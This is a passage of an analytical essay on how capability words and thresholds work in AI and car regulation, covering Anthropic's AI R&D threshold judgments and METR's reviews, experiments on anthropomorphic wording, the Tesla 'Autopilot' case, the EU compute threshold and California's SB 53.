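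Anthropic accepted that the gains were above the earlier trend but concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It attributed the gains to human research instead of AI, and in daily use the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, especially senior ones. The system card called this a qualitative judgement, held "with less confidence than for any prior model".

Judging what caused the gains requires an estimate of how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and outsiders had little evidence to check that estimate against. Anthropic conceded that the basis of its judgement was hard to make clear to others. METR later gave the judgement some support, since it thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

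### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The next dispute concerned a very small difference. In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the central estimate in that version was just below 2, and that Anthropic considered a higher true figure plausible but a lower one more likely. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures. In Anthropic's own example, an acceleration of 1.97 instead of 2 would mean a yearly scale-up of about 76-fold instead of 81-fold.

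"Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but it is also true of 1.1. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have told readers more. Both phrases are neutral in wording, but "less than 2" sounds like an all-clear and "roughly 2" sounds like a warning because 2 is the threshold.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. "Plausibly crossed" and "probably not crossed" can describe the same belief, such as a 35% chance that the models had crossed the threshold.

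METR staff had also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic on a longer study. Bot Mutiny reports that they estimated the scores of Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers go faster. That reason also involves a value judgement about whether the danger of a faster race outweighs the public's interest in checking the claim.

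### Claude Mythos 5.2

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it did not think the model had met the R&D threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". METR (2026), which tested the model before release, also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

The next day, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In the amended text, which Zinner quotes, the company stated that it *had* met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The two documents don't contradict each other, because full replacement is a capability of a particular model, whereas acceleration happens across a whole company, and Anthropic's definition allows it to "observe or expect" the doubling. A journalist who read only the system card could still honestly report that Anthropic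 was below the threshold.

A good reason to count expectations is that evidence of faster progress arrives late. By the time the scores go up, the research that raised them is over, so a company that waited for proof would start its precautions after the period they were meant to cover. But the verdict then depends on forecasts, and Anthropic has not published which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects from them.

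In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the ruling on the model itself and calls such decisions "a function of vibes". He says Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the new model is moderately better than the old one, and then decides whether that amounts to a new level. He thinks most of these decisions are good.

The evidence on biological weapons fits his description. Graders estimated that the work Anthropic's test teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken people 15 working days to reproduce without it. The estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic ruled that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Mowshowitz agrees, but says Anthropic should explain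 what higher number would have changed the answer. Without that number, readers can see that the model has improved but can't tell how far it is from the threshold.

The consequences of reaching the R&D threshold are also unclear. Anthropic plans to keep logs of all critical development work, have AI search them for signs of trouble, carry out ambitious security projects and publish its findings. The plan does not include a pause, although a separate commitment would require Anthropic to delay development in some cases, for example if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Since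 version 3.1, the policy has made explicit that Anthropic may pause whenever it sees fit, so reaching the threshold doesn't determine whether it pauses.

### Keeping the values in the threshold

A defender of thresholds could compare them to speed limits. Legislators weigh deaths against journey times and choose a limit of 70 miles an hour. A police officer then measures a car's speed, and the officer's opinions about road deaths don't affect the reading. A company's board could likewise decide how much danger to accept and set the threshold accordingly, so that evaluators would only have to measure whether a model reaches it. A supporter of the value-free ideal could accept this arrangement, because value judgments would go into setting the threshold but not into the measurement.

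People can already check parts of Anthropic's policy without agreeing about AI or where the thresholds should be. An accountant with any opinion of AI could check whether models cost less than five times as much as the staff they replace. METR could calculate 1.97 from Anthropic's figures without judging whether the threshold should be 2.

"Significantly help" is vague in the same way as a road sign telling motorists not to drive too fast. Whoever applies the threshold has to decide how much help is significant, and so sets part of the standard while applying it. A board could settle this in advance by choosing a number, such as a doubling of the volunteers' success rate.

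When a measurement is uncertain, someone must also decide how much benefit of the doubt to give. This hardly matters for a police officer's device, which is accurate to within a mile or two an hour, but it can decide the result when estimates of AI progress run from 1.1 to 2.9. The board could set this in advance too, for example by requiring precautions whenever the chance of a doubling exceeds 10%. Staff would then have known that a survey whose lowest answer was "below 50%" was too coarse to use. Evaluators would no longer be deciding how much risk other people should bear, though they would still have to estimate the chance, and Douglas's point about earlier stages of research applies to the breakpoints and follow-ups that go into that estimate.

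Other judgements are harder to make in advance. Until July 2026, version 3 of Anthropic's policy did not make clear whether AI that merely prevented a slowdown would count, and staff came across the question while trying to apply the threshold. A company may also learn facts that give it good reason to change a threshold. In 2024 Anthropic stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, because it had come to believe that the ability did not require them at the level it had first set. It also stopped specifying tests in advance, because it thought they could miss new risks or be too strict. If nobody could revise a threshold, values and measurement would stay separate, but the company might measure the wrong thing for years.

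The comparison also assumes that different people set the limit, measure the speed and pay the fine. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a senior official responsible for the policy propose changes to the thresholds and make the final decision on each risk assessment, and the company bears the cost of any delay. The board has to approve changes to the policy, and outside reviewers such as METR provide a further check. But METR reviewed the Opus 4.6 report under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication of the review. Anthropic didn't use the veto, and METR wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive information.

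## Does wording change how risky people think AI is?

METR objected to the wording of Anthropic's staff survey because the questions may have nudged the people answering them. Many complaints about capability reports depend on a similar assumption, that readers will judge a system differently if the same facts are worded differently. If they do, wording can stop a report from being neutral in effect. Critics have predicted both that mental words such as "thinks" will make people trust AI too much and that they will make people fear it too much. Researchers have only recently begun to test such predictions.

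### What a fair test needs

An experimenter needs two texts that contain the same facts, and these can be hard to write. "Solved 78 of 100 problems" and "failed on 22 of 100 problems" contain the same facts. But "the model reasoned about the contract" makes a claim that "the model produced text about the contract" does not, so readers who think better of the model after the first sentence may do so because they believe that claim.

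Researchers should assign texts to readers at random. It also helps to give another group a text that ought to change almost anyone's mind. If even that text has no effect, participants may not have been reading carefully, and finding no difference between the other two texts is weak evidence that wording doesn't matter.

Small effects take a lot of people to find. By a common rule of thumb, the number of readers needed for each text is

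n ≈ 16 / d²

where d is the difference between the two groups' average answers, divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread) of individual answers. With that many readers, an experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. An effect of half a standard deviation takes 64 readers per text, while an effect of a tenth takes 1,600.

### Eight pages with and without mental words

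In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came close to meeting these conditions. They recruited 900 people in the United States and analysed the answers of the 815 who got at least seven of nine reading questions right. Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models or recommendation systems, which choose the films or products a website shows people. The pages were drawn from news features, explainers and company announcements.

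The text on each topic had two versions. One version of the language model text stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems were called "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other. A fifth group, of 97 people, read about catastrophic dangers from AI.

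Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five subjects: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society. Hou and colleagues turned the answers into 13 measures and compared the versions using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is how many times as likely the results are under one hypothesis as under another. A factor of 7 in favour of no effect means the results were seven times as likely if the wording made no difference as if it did.

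With the two topics combined, 12 of the 13 measures favoured no effect, with Bayes factors between 3.8 and 9.2. The other measure, on whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. The text about dangers did change people's minds. The Bayes factor in favour of a change was 37 for safety testing and more than 147,000 for AI's impact on society.

The average changes on the three subjects with five-point scales show the contrast:

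| Subject | Language models, human-like wording | Language models, plain wording | Recommendation systems, human-like wording | Recommendation systems, plain wording | Dangers of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is good for society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Safety testing works | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Humans could lose control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

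Averaged over the two topics, human-like wording made a difference of only about 0.03 points on each subject.

In the bottom row, only the differences between groups are informative, because Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after the reading. The first set included whether AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off, which is harder to agree with. This difference could explain the apparent fall in worry about losing control in every group, even among people who had just read about catastrophe. The text about dangers left its readers more worried about control than the other groups, an effect that a before-and-after test of one group could easily miss.

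In the same row, the topic of the text made roughly ten times as much difference as its wording. People who read about recommendation systems ended up almost 0.4 points less worried about control than people who read about language models, perhaps because they were still thinking of film suggestions when the researchers asked about AI that nobody could turn off.

The two versions of the language-model text didn't contain exactly the same facts. The human-like version describes understanding these models as a step towards "controlling future models", while the plain version describes it as a step towards "improving the reliability of future models". This difference should have made readers of the human-like version more worried about control. They weren't clearly more worried, so the mismatch makes the result more convincing.

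However, the experiment can't rule out a small effect. A Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers consider plausible, and Hou and colleagues' main analysis allowed for effects of around half a point on a five-point scale. Even the text about dangers had a smaller effect than that on the two subjects where it clearly changed minds. In the main analysis, 17 of the 26 results for separate topics favoured no effect by a factor of at least 3. When the researchers allowed for effects half as large, only five did, though none favoured an effect by that much either. By the rule of thumb, an experiment with about 360 readers per version had a good chance of detecting an effect of a fifth of a standard deviation, but not one of a tenth.

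### Trust, and the word "AI"

People may hold firmer opinions about AI in general than about a product they have never heard of. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, such as two drones or two legal advisers. They randomly gave one product in each pair a human-like description and the other a plain one. Asked which product they would trust for their own use, people chose the one with the human-like description 51% of the time, which could easily be due to chance.

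Some kinds of wording seemed to matter at first. In the first of two studies, people chose recommendation systems and personal assistants described with words for thinking, such as "know" and "decide", 56.5% of the time. In the second study, the researchers used the thinking words for tutoring and shopping apps instead, and the figure fell to 49.8%. Recommendation systems and personal assistants still did better with human-like descriptions, although these now used words for independent action. The first result may therefore have come from the type of product rather than from thinking words increasing trust.

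Participants often gave reasons for their choices that had nothing to do with wording. One would rather trust AI to transport goods than to transport people. Many distrusted both products and picked the one that could do less damage. Differences between the products may therefore have hidden a small effect of the descriptions.

In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, Dorsch and Deroy compared the effects of two words that developers and lawmakers use. They gave 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI" and then asked them about AI that assists drivers. The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how far they held it accountable or how confident they felt about using it.

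Two of eight other ratings were higher in the "trustworthy" group. One was how easy the technology would be to learn. That difference was barely significant, and eight independent tests would produce at least one significant result by chance about a third of the time. The other was agreement that the technology cares about our well-being. The evidence for that difference was stronger, but this group had just read in the guidelines that trustworthy AI "should care about ethical norms", so people may have been repeating that. Dorsch and Deroy acknowledge this problem.

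Wording had larger effects when people saw almost nothing but a label. Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021), in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, showed each of 397 people one of ten terms, such as "algorithm", "robot" or "artificial intelligence", with no description of a system. The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in how familiar the system seemed and 18% of the variation in how competent it seemed. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more competent than "machine learning", "automated system" or "decision support system". But the term had no significant effect on whether people thought the system would outperform a human at 13 tasks, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

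In a second study, 622 people read a short story in which either a manager or a system with one of six labels made a decision about a worker. They trusted the system less, and considered it less fair, when it was called "artificial intelligence" than when it was called an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model". A label can therefore make a system sound both more capable and less trustworthy, so it isn't enough to ask whether the label makes the system sound better. The effect also depended on the system's task. Of the six labels, "sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings when the system evaluated workers' performance and the worst when it assigned them maintenance jobs.

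Terms such as "robot" and "statistical model" differ in meaning, so people who know nothing else about a system can sensibly treat its label as information. A robot, for example, usually has a body, unlike a statistical model.

### Credit and blame

In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait for $432,500 after announcing that it was "not the product of a human mind". A group of Parisian artists had selected, printed and marketed the image. They had apparently adapted code by a 19-year-old programmer, who received none of the money.

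Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, tested whether such language affects who people think deserves credit. Some participants read about an AI tool that a human artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted for itself. The second group gave more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist. When participants divided $400,000 in prize money or fines among the people involved, the amounts followed the same pattern.

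Some critics fear that describing AI in human terms lets everyone behind a system avoid responsibility. In this experiment, it mostly shifted responsibility from one person to another. But the term "AI artist" also implies that the system did more of the work, so readers may have reasonably inferred that the human did less.

In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, Petersen and Almor (2025) studied blame for a more serious harm. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose bad medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the model "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". In the other, its makers had designed it to give accurate advice, and the text did not call the dangerous recommendation an error.

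On a 100-point scale, students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 in the first version and 49.1 in the second. They rated the company's at 72.1 and 69.3, a small difference in the opposite direction to the researchers' prediction. Effects appeared only when a statistical model accounted for the students' experience with AI. In that model, less experienced students blamed the AI more when the story presented it as an agent, and the agent version also reduced blame for the company, which would matter to a company facing a lawsuit. But with about 60 students per version, the study could reliably detect only effects of around half a standard deviation or more, and the results only just reached significance, so someone should repeat it with many more people.

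### What drivers thought "Autopilot" allowed

Product names had the clearest effect on beliefs about safe use. In *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, reports its survey of more than 2,000 drivers about five systems that could steer and control speed but needed the driver's constant attention. Each driver answered questions about two of the systems' names, chosen at random, without being told who made the systems or what they did.

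Forty-eight per cent of people asked about Tesla's "Autopilot" thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. The figure was 33% or lower for each of the other names, which included "Super Cruise" and "Traffic Jam Assist". Six per cent thought it would be all right to nap while using Autopilot, compared with 3% for the other names. California regulators later challenged the name "Autopilot" as misleading.

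Going by the names, drivers were also more willing to let go of the wheel with Autopilot than with Super Cruise, even though Super Cruise was the only one of the five systems that did not warn drivers who let go. It used a camera to check that they were watching the road.

Some of them probably recognised Autopilot as Tesla's system, so its reputation may explain part of the gap. Owners also know more about a system than its name. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* describes a later survey of people who used such systems. Super Cruise users were the most likely to say that something they considered unsafe became safe when the system was on. IIHS thinks the systems' design and marketing probably contributed. Television advertisements for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song.

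### Names, verbs and headlines

Names that imply a permitted use may affect perceived risk more than mental verbs do. One plausible reason is that "Autopilot" suggests drivers can stop steering, while "the model thinks" doesn't indicate whether a reader should rely on the model's tax advice.

But the studies also differed in how much else people knew. The drivers had only a name, while Hou and colleagues' participants had eight pages. Langer and colleagues found that even ordinary labels such as "algorithm" had large effects when people had no other information, which suggests that this difference matters too. Testing both kinds of wording on people who get only a headline and on people who get a full description could separate the two explanations. Until then, the safest conclusion is that wording matters most when readers have little other information, and that names implying a permitted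 use are probably the riskiest kind.

Someone who sees only a headline about a capability report is more like the drivers than like Hou and colleagues' participants. "Expert-level" also encourages people to rely on a system, so it may affect readers more as "Autopilot" does than as "thinks" does. None of these experiments tested that. Both versions of Hou and colleagues' language-model text compared a model with PhD students, so we can't tell from the experiment how the comparison affected readers.

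None of these studies presented the same AI test result as both a success rate and a failure rate. There is reason to expect an effect from a 1982 medical experiment, in which Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Fewer people chose surgery when the figures showed how many patients died than when equivalent figures showed how many survived. Doctors were as susceptible as patients. Replacing "thinks" with "processes" may matter less, and people who want neutral reports might do better to focus on the choice between "solved 78" and "failed on 22".

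Single-session studies also can't show how years of reading about machines that think would affect people. If every article shifted opinion by 0.03 points and the shifts added up, about 13 articles would change people's view of AI's impact on society as much as the text about dangers did. But the shifts could just as well fade by the next morning, and 0.03 is too small to distinguish from zero in an experiment of this size. Hou and colleagues tested whether readers pick up human-like language by asking them to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading. The human-like text about language models did not make people use more such language than the plain text did, which is mild evidence against one way the effect could build up.

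Experts and officials are mostly missing from this research. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who had a computing degree or had taken a course in AI, and half of Petersen and Almor's students rated their experience of AI at 10 out of 100 or lower. Petersen and Almor suggest that experience may protect people from being misled by a verb, but McNeil's results with doctors show that expertise doesn't always protect people from the framing of a number. Wording may also affect what officials do without changing their opinion. If a rule requires safeguards for any model that has "crossed" a threshold, an official has to act on that word whether or not it alarms them.

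## When the law depends on capability words

Several laws already attach consequences to capability words. California threatened to stop Tesla from selling cars because of how the company named its driving software. The European Union places extra duties on developers whose AI models have "high-impact capabilities", and another California law applies to risks that meet its definition of "catastrophic".

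### "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and filed a complaint in July 2022, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The DMV objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement on Tesla's website that the system could make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Drivers had to watch the road the whole time.

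Later in 2022, the California Legislature passed a law, *Senate Bill No. 1398*, that bans naming or marketing partial automation in a way that implies, or would "lead a reasonable person to believe", that the car is autonomous or that the feature does something it doesn't.

An administrative law judge heard the case over five days in July 2025, found both names misleading, and proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in California for 30 days. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the department adopted the findings on December 16 but reduced the penalty. It permanently stayed the suspension of the manufacturing licence and gave Tesla 60 days to address its use of "Autopilot" or have its dealer licence suspended for 30 days. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". On February 17, the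 DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla had dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing and would keep both licences.

Tesla is still contesting the finding. *Tesla pushes back against California's regulators* (Petrow-Cohen, 2026) reports that the company sued in February to reverse the order and regain the right to use both names.

### Why the warnings did not save the names

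Tesla's strongest argument, made in a court filing that Petrow-Cohen quotes, is that it repeatedly warned every buyer and user that the cars were not autonomous. If every customer read the warnings, the names may not have misled anyone.

The judge treated the two names differently. Electrek, a site openly hostile to Tesla's marketing, reports in *FSD false advertising case* that the judge called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". A warning next to a false name contradicts the name, so buyers have to guess which to believe. Tesla replied that no reasonable person would take the name literally, an awkward argument given that it sold the feature for thousands of dollars.

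"Autopilot" was a harder case because aircraft autopilots also need a pilot. The judge held that Tesla had used an ambiguous word in a way that misled people and left room for denial, but did not find the name unambiguously false. Most drivers know only the everyday sense of the word and lack pilots' training in what an autopilot can't do.

The wording of the 2022 law also counts against Tesla's argument. The law requires sellers to give every buyer a notice that clearly describes the feature's functions and limits, and it separately bans misleading names. If a clear notice excused a misleading name, the ban would add very little, since every seller who obeyed the law would already have given the notice. Buyers also get the notice when they collect the car, after the name may already have influenced them.

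Tesla also argues that the DMV never proved that real customers were confused. The 2022 law doesn't ask for that proof, only for what a reasonable person would believe, but the judge did consider surveys. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* reports that a poll by Tesla's own expert found about a third of buyers at least partly confused by the names. (Almost half the drivers in the insurance institute's earlier survey thought "Autopilot" made it safe to let go of the wheel.)

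A third of buyers is a lot of people, but most buyers understood. Surveys can't settle whether the confused third were reasonable, because "reasonable" is itself a thick word. People use it both to describe how ordinary people think and to approve of that thinking. To apply it, a judge has to decide how carefully buyers should read and how plainly companies should write.

Otherwise the case had little to do with value-neutrality. "Autopilot" contains no praise, and a judge can find it misleading without any opinion on whether self-driving cars are a good thing. American courts usually tolerate puffery, which is vague praise that no sensible buyer would treat as a factual promise. So a carmaker could probably call its system "Amazing Drive", a name that is plainly not neutral, and have less trouble than Tesla did with "Autopilot". An AI developer that advertised an "expert-level" model would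 fall somewhere in between, since some buyers would hear a boast and others a promise about the quality of its advice.

Free speech is also a weak defence. Tesla claimed in 2023 that California's rules restricted truthful speech. The DMV replied that the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech (Agraz, 2025, *Tesla Faces License Suspension in California for Allegedly Misleading Autopilot Ads*). Both arguments therefore depend on whether the names misled anyone.

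### What Tesla meant by "capability"

At a 2024 hearing, Tesla's lawyers argued that "Full Self-Driving Capability" meant the cars would be able to drive themselves after future software updates, not that they already could (Insurance Journal, 2024).

Harding and Sharadin define capability similarly, saying that a model has one if it reliably succeeds under some conditions. But Tesla's conditions included software that nobody had yet written. By that standard, any laptop has the capability to do whatever future software will let it do. The judge who decided the case in 2025 rejected the idea that the marketing copy only described future plans, because Tesla had written it in the present tense.

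For many cars, even the promise about the future was wrong. Migliaccio & Rathod's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), written by lawyers for a man who paid $7,000 for the feature in 2020, quotes what Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors in April 2026. He said that Hardware 3, the computer system in many older Teslas, "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD". Musk uses "capability" in its ordinary sense, and no software update could make the promise true for those cars.

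Buyers who want their money back face a different legal standard from the DMV's. On October 16, 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let thousands of Californians sue Tesla together. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), the judges held that the buyers couldn't show they had all been exposed to Tesla's statement about its hardware. The judges did not decide whether the statement was false. Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class* reports that the drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. A regulator can win by showing what a reasonable person would have believed, while buyers who sue as a group may also have to show what each of them saw.

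### Numbered levels instead of names

Engineers already had a more neutral vocabulary. SAE International, formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers, divides driving automation into six levels, which run roughly as follows:

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brief emergency help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
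| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Takes over when the system asks |
| 4 | Drives under set conditions and can stop safely by itself | Nothing under those conditions |
| 5 | Drives wherever a person could | Nothing |

California counts a car as autonomous from Level 3 upwards, and the systems that Tesla sold as Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are at Level 2. The label "Level 2" is not praise and doesn't suggest that a driver can stop paying attention, and Tesla's admirers and critics can both accept it.

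But the levels describe who is responsible for watching the road, not how well the system drives. A Level 2 system might go a thousand miles without a mistake, while a Level 3 system might work only in slow motorway traffic. A buyer who assumes Level 3 is simply better than Level 2 could choose the wrong car. Most people would also need the table to know that "Level 2" means they must keep watching.

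Classifying a car can also depend partly on its manufacturer's intentions, not just on measurement. The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which contains rules for testing autonomous vehicles, covers cars that can operate at Levels 3 to 5 and cars "designed with the goal of" doing so. To decide whether a car qualifies, officials may use demonstrations, reports from other agencies and even media coverage.

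People can also make false claims in neutral terms. In October 2016, according to the complaint by Migliaccio & Rathod, Musk said that every car leaving Tesla's factory had the "hardware necessary for Level 5 Autonomy". A customer who looked up Level 5 would have formed a more precise false belief than one who knew only the name "Autopilot".

Ordinary words may serve buyers better than SAE's numbered levels. In October 2026 Tesla renamed its software "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites, as The Munich Eye's *Tesla renames driving software in Europe amid criticism* reports. Someone who has never heard of SAE can tell from that name that a person is still driving.

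### "High-impact capabilities" in Europe

The EU's AI Act gives developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" extra duties, such as testing for dangers and reporting serious incidents. A model enters this class mainly by having "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to July 27, 2026, still gives high-impact capabilities as the criterion.

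Under the definition, whether a model has "high-impact" capabilities depends on its rank among other models, though the term sounds like a claim about effects on the world. If all the leading models were harmless, the best of them would still have high-impact capabilities. A model can also lose them without changing, once its competitors improve. Anyone applying the definition has to decide how many models count as "the most advanced" and which tests to rank them on.

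Because capabilities are hard to rank, the Act also uses a number. In the text of Article 51 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations. A floating-point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb for estimating the total is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

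where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and D is the number of tokens of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the line. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

This threshold is much clearer than "high-impact". Developers can estimate the figure before training, and a campaigner and an investor who saw the same records would get the same answer. It also carries very little inductive risk, except for models close to the threshold. A developer can still try to rebut the presumption by arguing that its model does not pose systemic risks.

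The threshold measures training computation, but the concern is what a model can do. The Act's preamble, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, calls training computation only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, developers can reproduce a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 3.3 × 10^24 after one year and 1.1 × 10^24 after two. The total also leaves out the computation a model uses while answering, even though reasoning for longer can improve its answers.

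Three invented models show how the definition and the number can come apart. Suppose the best score on some index of capabilities was 100 in 2024 and is 160 in 2026:

| Model | Score | Training operations | Matches the best of 2024? | Matches the best of 2026? | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship from 2024 | 100 | 3 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Small, efficient model from 2026 | 110 | 5 × 10^24 | Yes | No | No |
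| Flagship from 2026 | 160 | 5 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The small model is more capable than the old flagship, but neither test covers it. If officials had good reason to worry about what the old flagship could help people do, they have at least as much reason to worry about the small one.

A supporter of the relative definition could answer that the small model has become less dangerous. Criminals in 2026 can use better models, so the small one adds little to what they can already do, and defenders have had two years to prepare. This is a good answer if the better models are equally easy to misuse, but not if they have strong safeguards and anyone can download the small model without any.

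The presumption also still applies to real models that are far from the most advanced today. Lexis+, a legal news service, cites estimates by Epoch AI that OpenAI's o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's Large 2, all from 2024, exceeded the threshold.

Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold, and the preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, calls for adding benchmarks and other indicators of capability. The Commission would have to raise the threshold to keep covering only the leading models, because their developers use more and more computation. But it would have to lower the threshold to keep covering every model as capable as the leaders of 2024, because such models can be trained with less and less computation. Measurements alone can't determine which is right, so the Commission has to decide whether the law is meant for the most advanced models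 or for all models that can do certain things.

In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) also recommends starting with a threshold of 10^25 operations, but only for companies that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic accepts that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, and suggests that lawmakers may eventually need a threshold based on capabilities. Lawmakers would then have to define those capabilities, and would face the same difficulties that companies have with phrases such as "significantly help".

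### Two meanings of "catastrophic"

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, requires large AI developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. It defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most powerful models will materially contribute to either of these outcomes in a single incident:

- the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people
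- more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it

The incident must also involve certain behaviour by the model, such as giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

Because the thresholds are numbers, people who think 50 is far too high or far too low can still agree that an attack that injured 12 people and did little damage falls below them. But other words in the definition require judgment. If a model supplied two of the twenty steps needed to make a weapon, someone has to decide whether it "materially" contributed. Whether its help was "expert-level" depends on which experts' help it resembles.

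Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic" in its plain sense, without SB 53's numbers. Its threshold for novel weapons, for example, compares the possible harm with that of COVID-19, which killed far more than 50 people. The company's June proposal defines catastrophic risk in terms of "significant death, injury, or damage". A footnote recommends following SB 53, but someone who read only the main text would not learn that the state had already put a number on "significant".

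One report could therefore use the word in both senses. A developer might see a 3% chance that its model will carry out a cyberattack costing $2 billion next year, and a one in 10,000 chance that it will help cause a pandemic. If the developer has pandemics in mind, it could honestly write that "catastrophic risk is very low". A California official reading that sentence under the state's definition would be badly misinformed, because a $2 billion cyberattack is a catastrophe under SB 53.

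The definition in SB 53 also leaves out events that most people would call catastrophes, such as a small group using AI to take over a country without injuring anyone or destroying property. A thousand separate frauds of $2 million each would not meet the definition either, because no single one comes close to $1 billion.

### Has wording changed regulation?

The best evidence that capability words have influenced the law comes from cars. Agraz reports that California's legislators passed the 2022 law partly because they believed that names such as "Autopilot" were confusing drivers and making roads less safe. Tesla's wording therefore helped to produce a law, but that law regulates wording and did not change how well a Level 2 system has to drive.

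Europe may provide a stronger example. Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026) reports that Tesla dropped the name "Full Self-Driving" to help win approval for the system. If regulators approved the same software under a new name after refusing it under the old one, whether people could use it would have depended on the name. So far, the change shows only that Tesla thought the old name made approval harder to get.

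There is even less evidence for AI models. The experiments on wording included almost no officials, so they don't show whether a legislator who reads that a model "reasons" would regulate it differently from one who reads that it "produces text".

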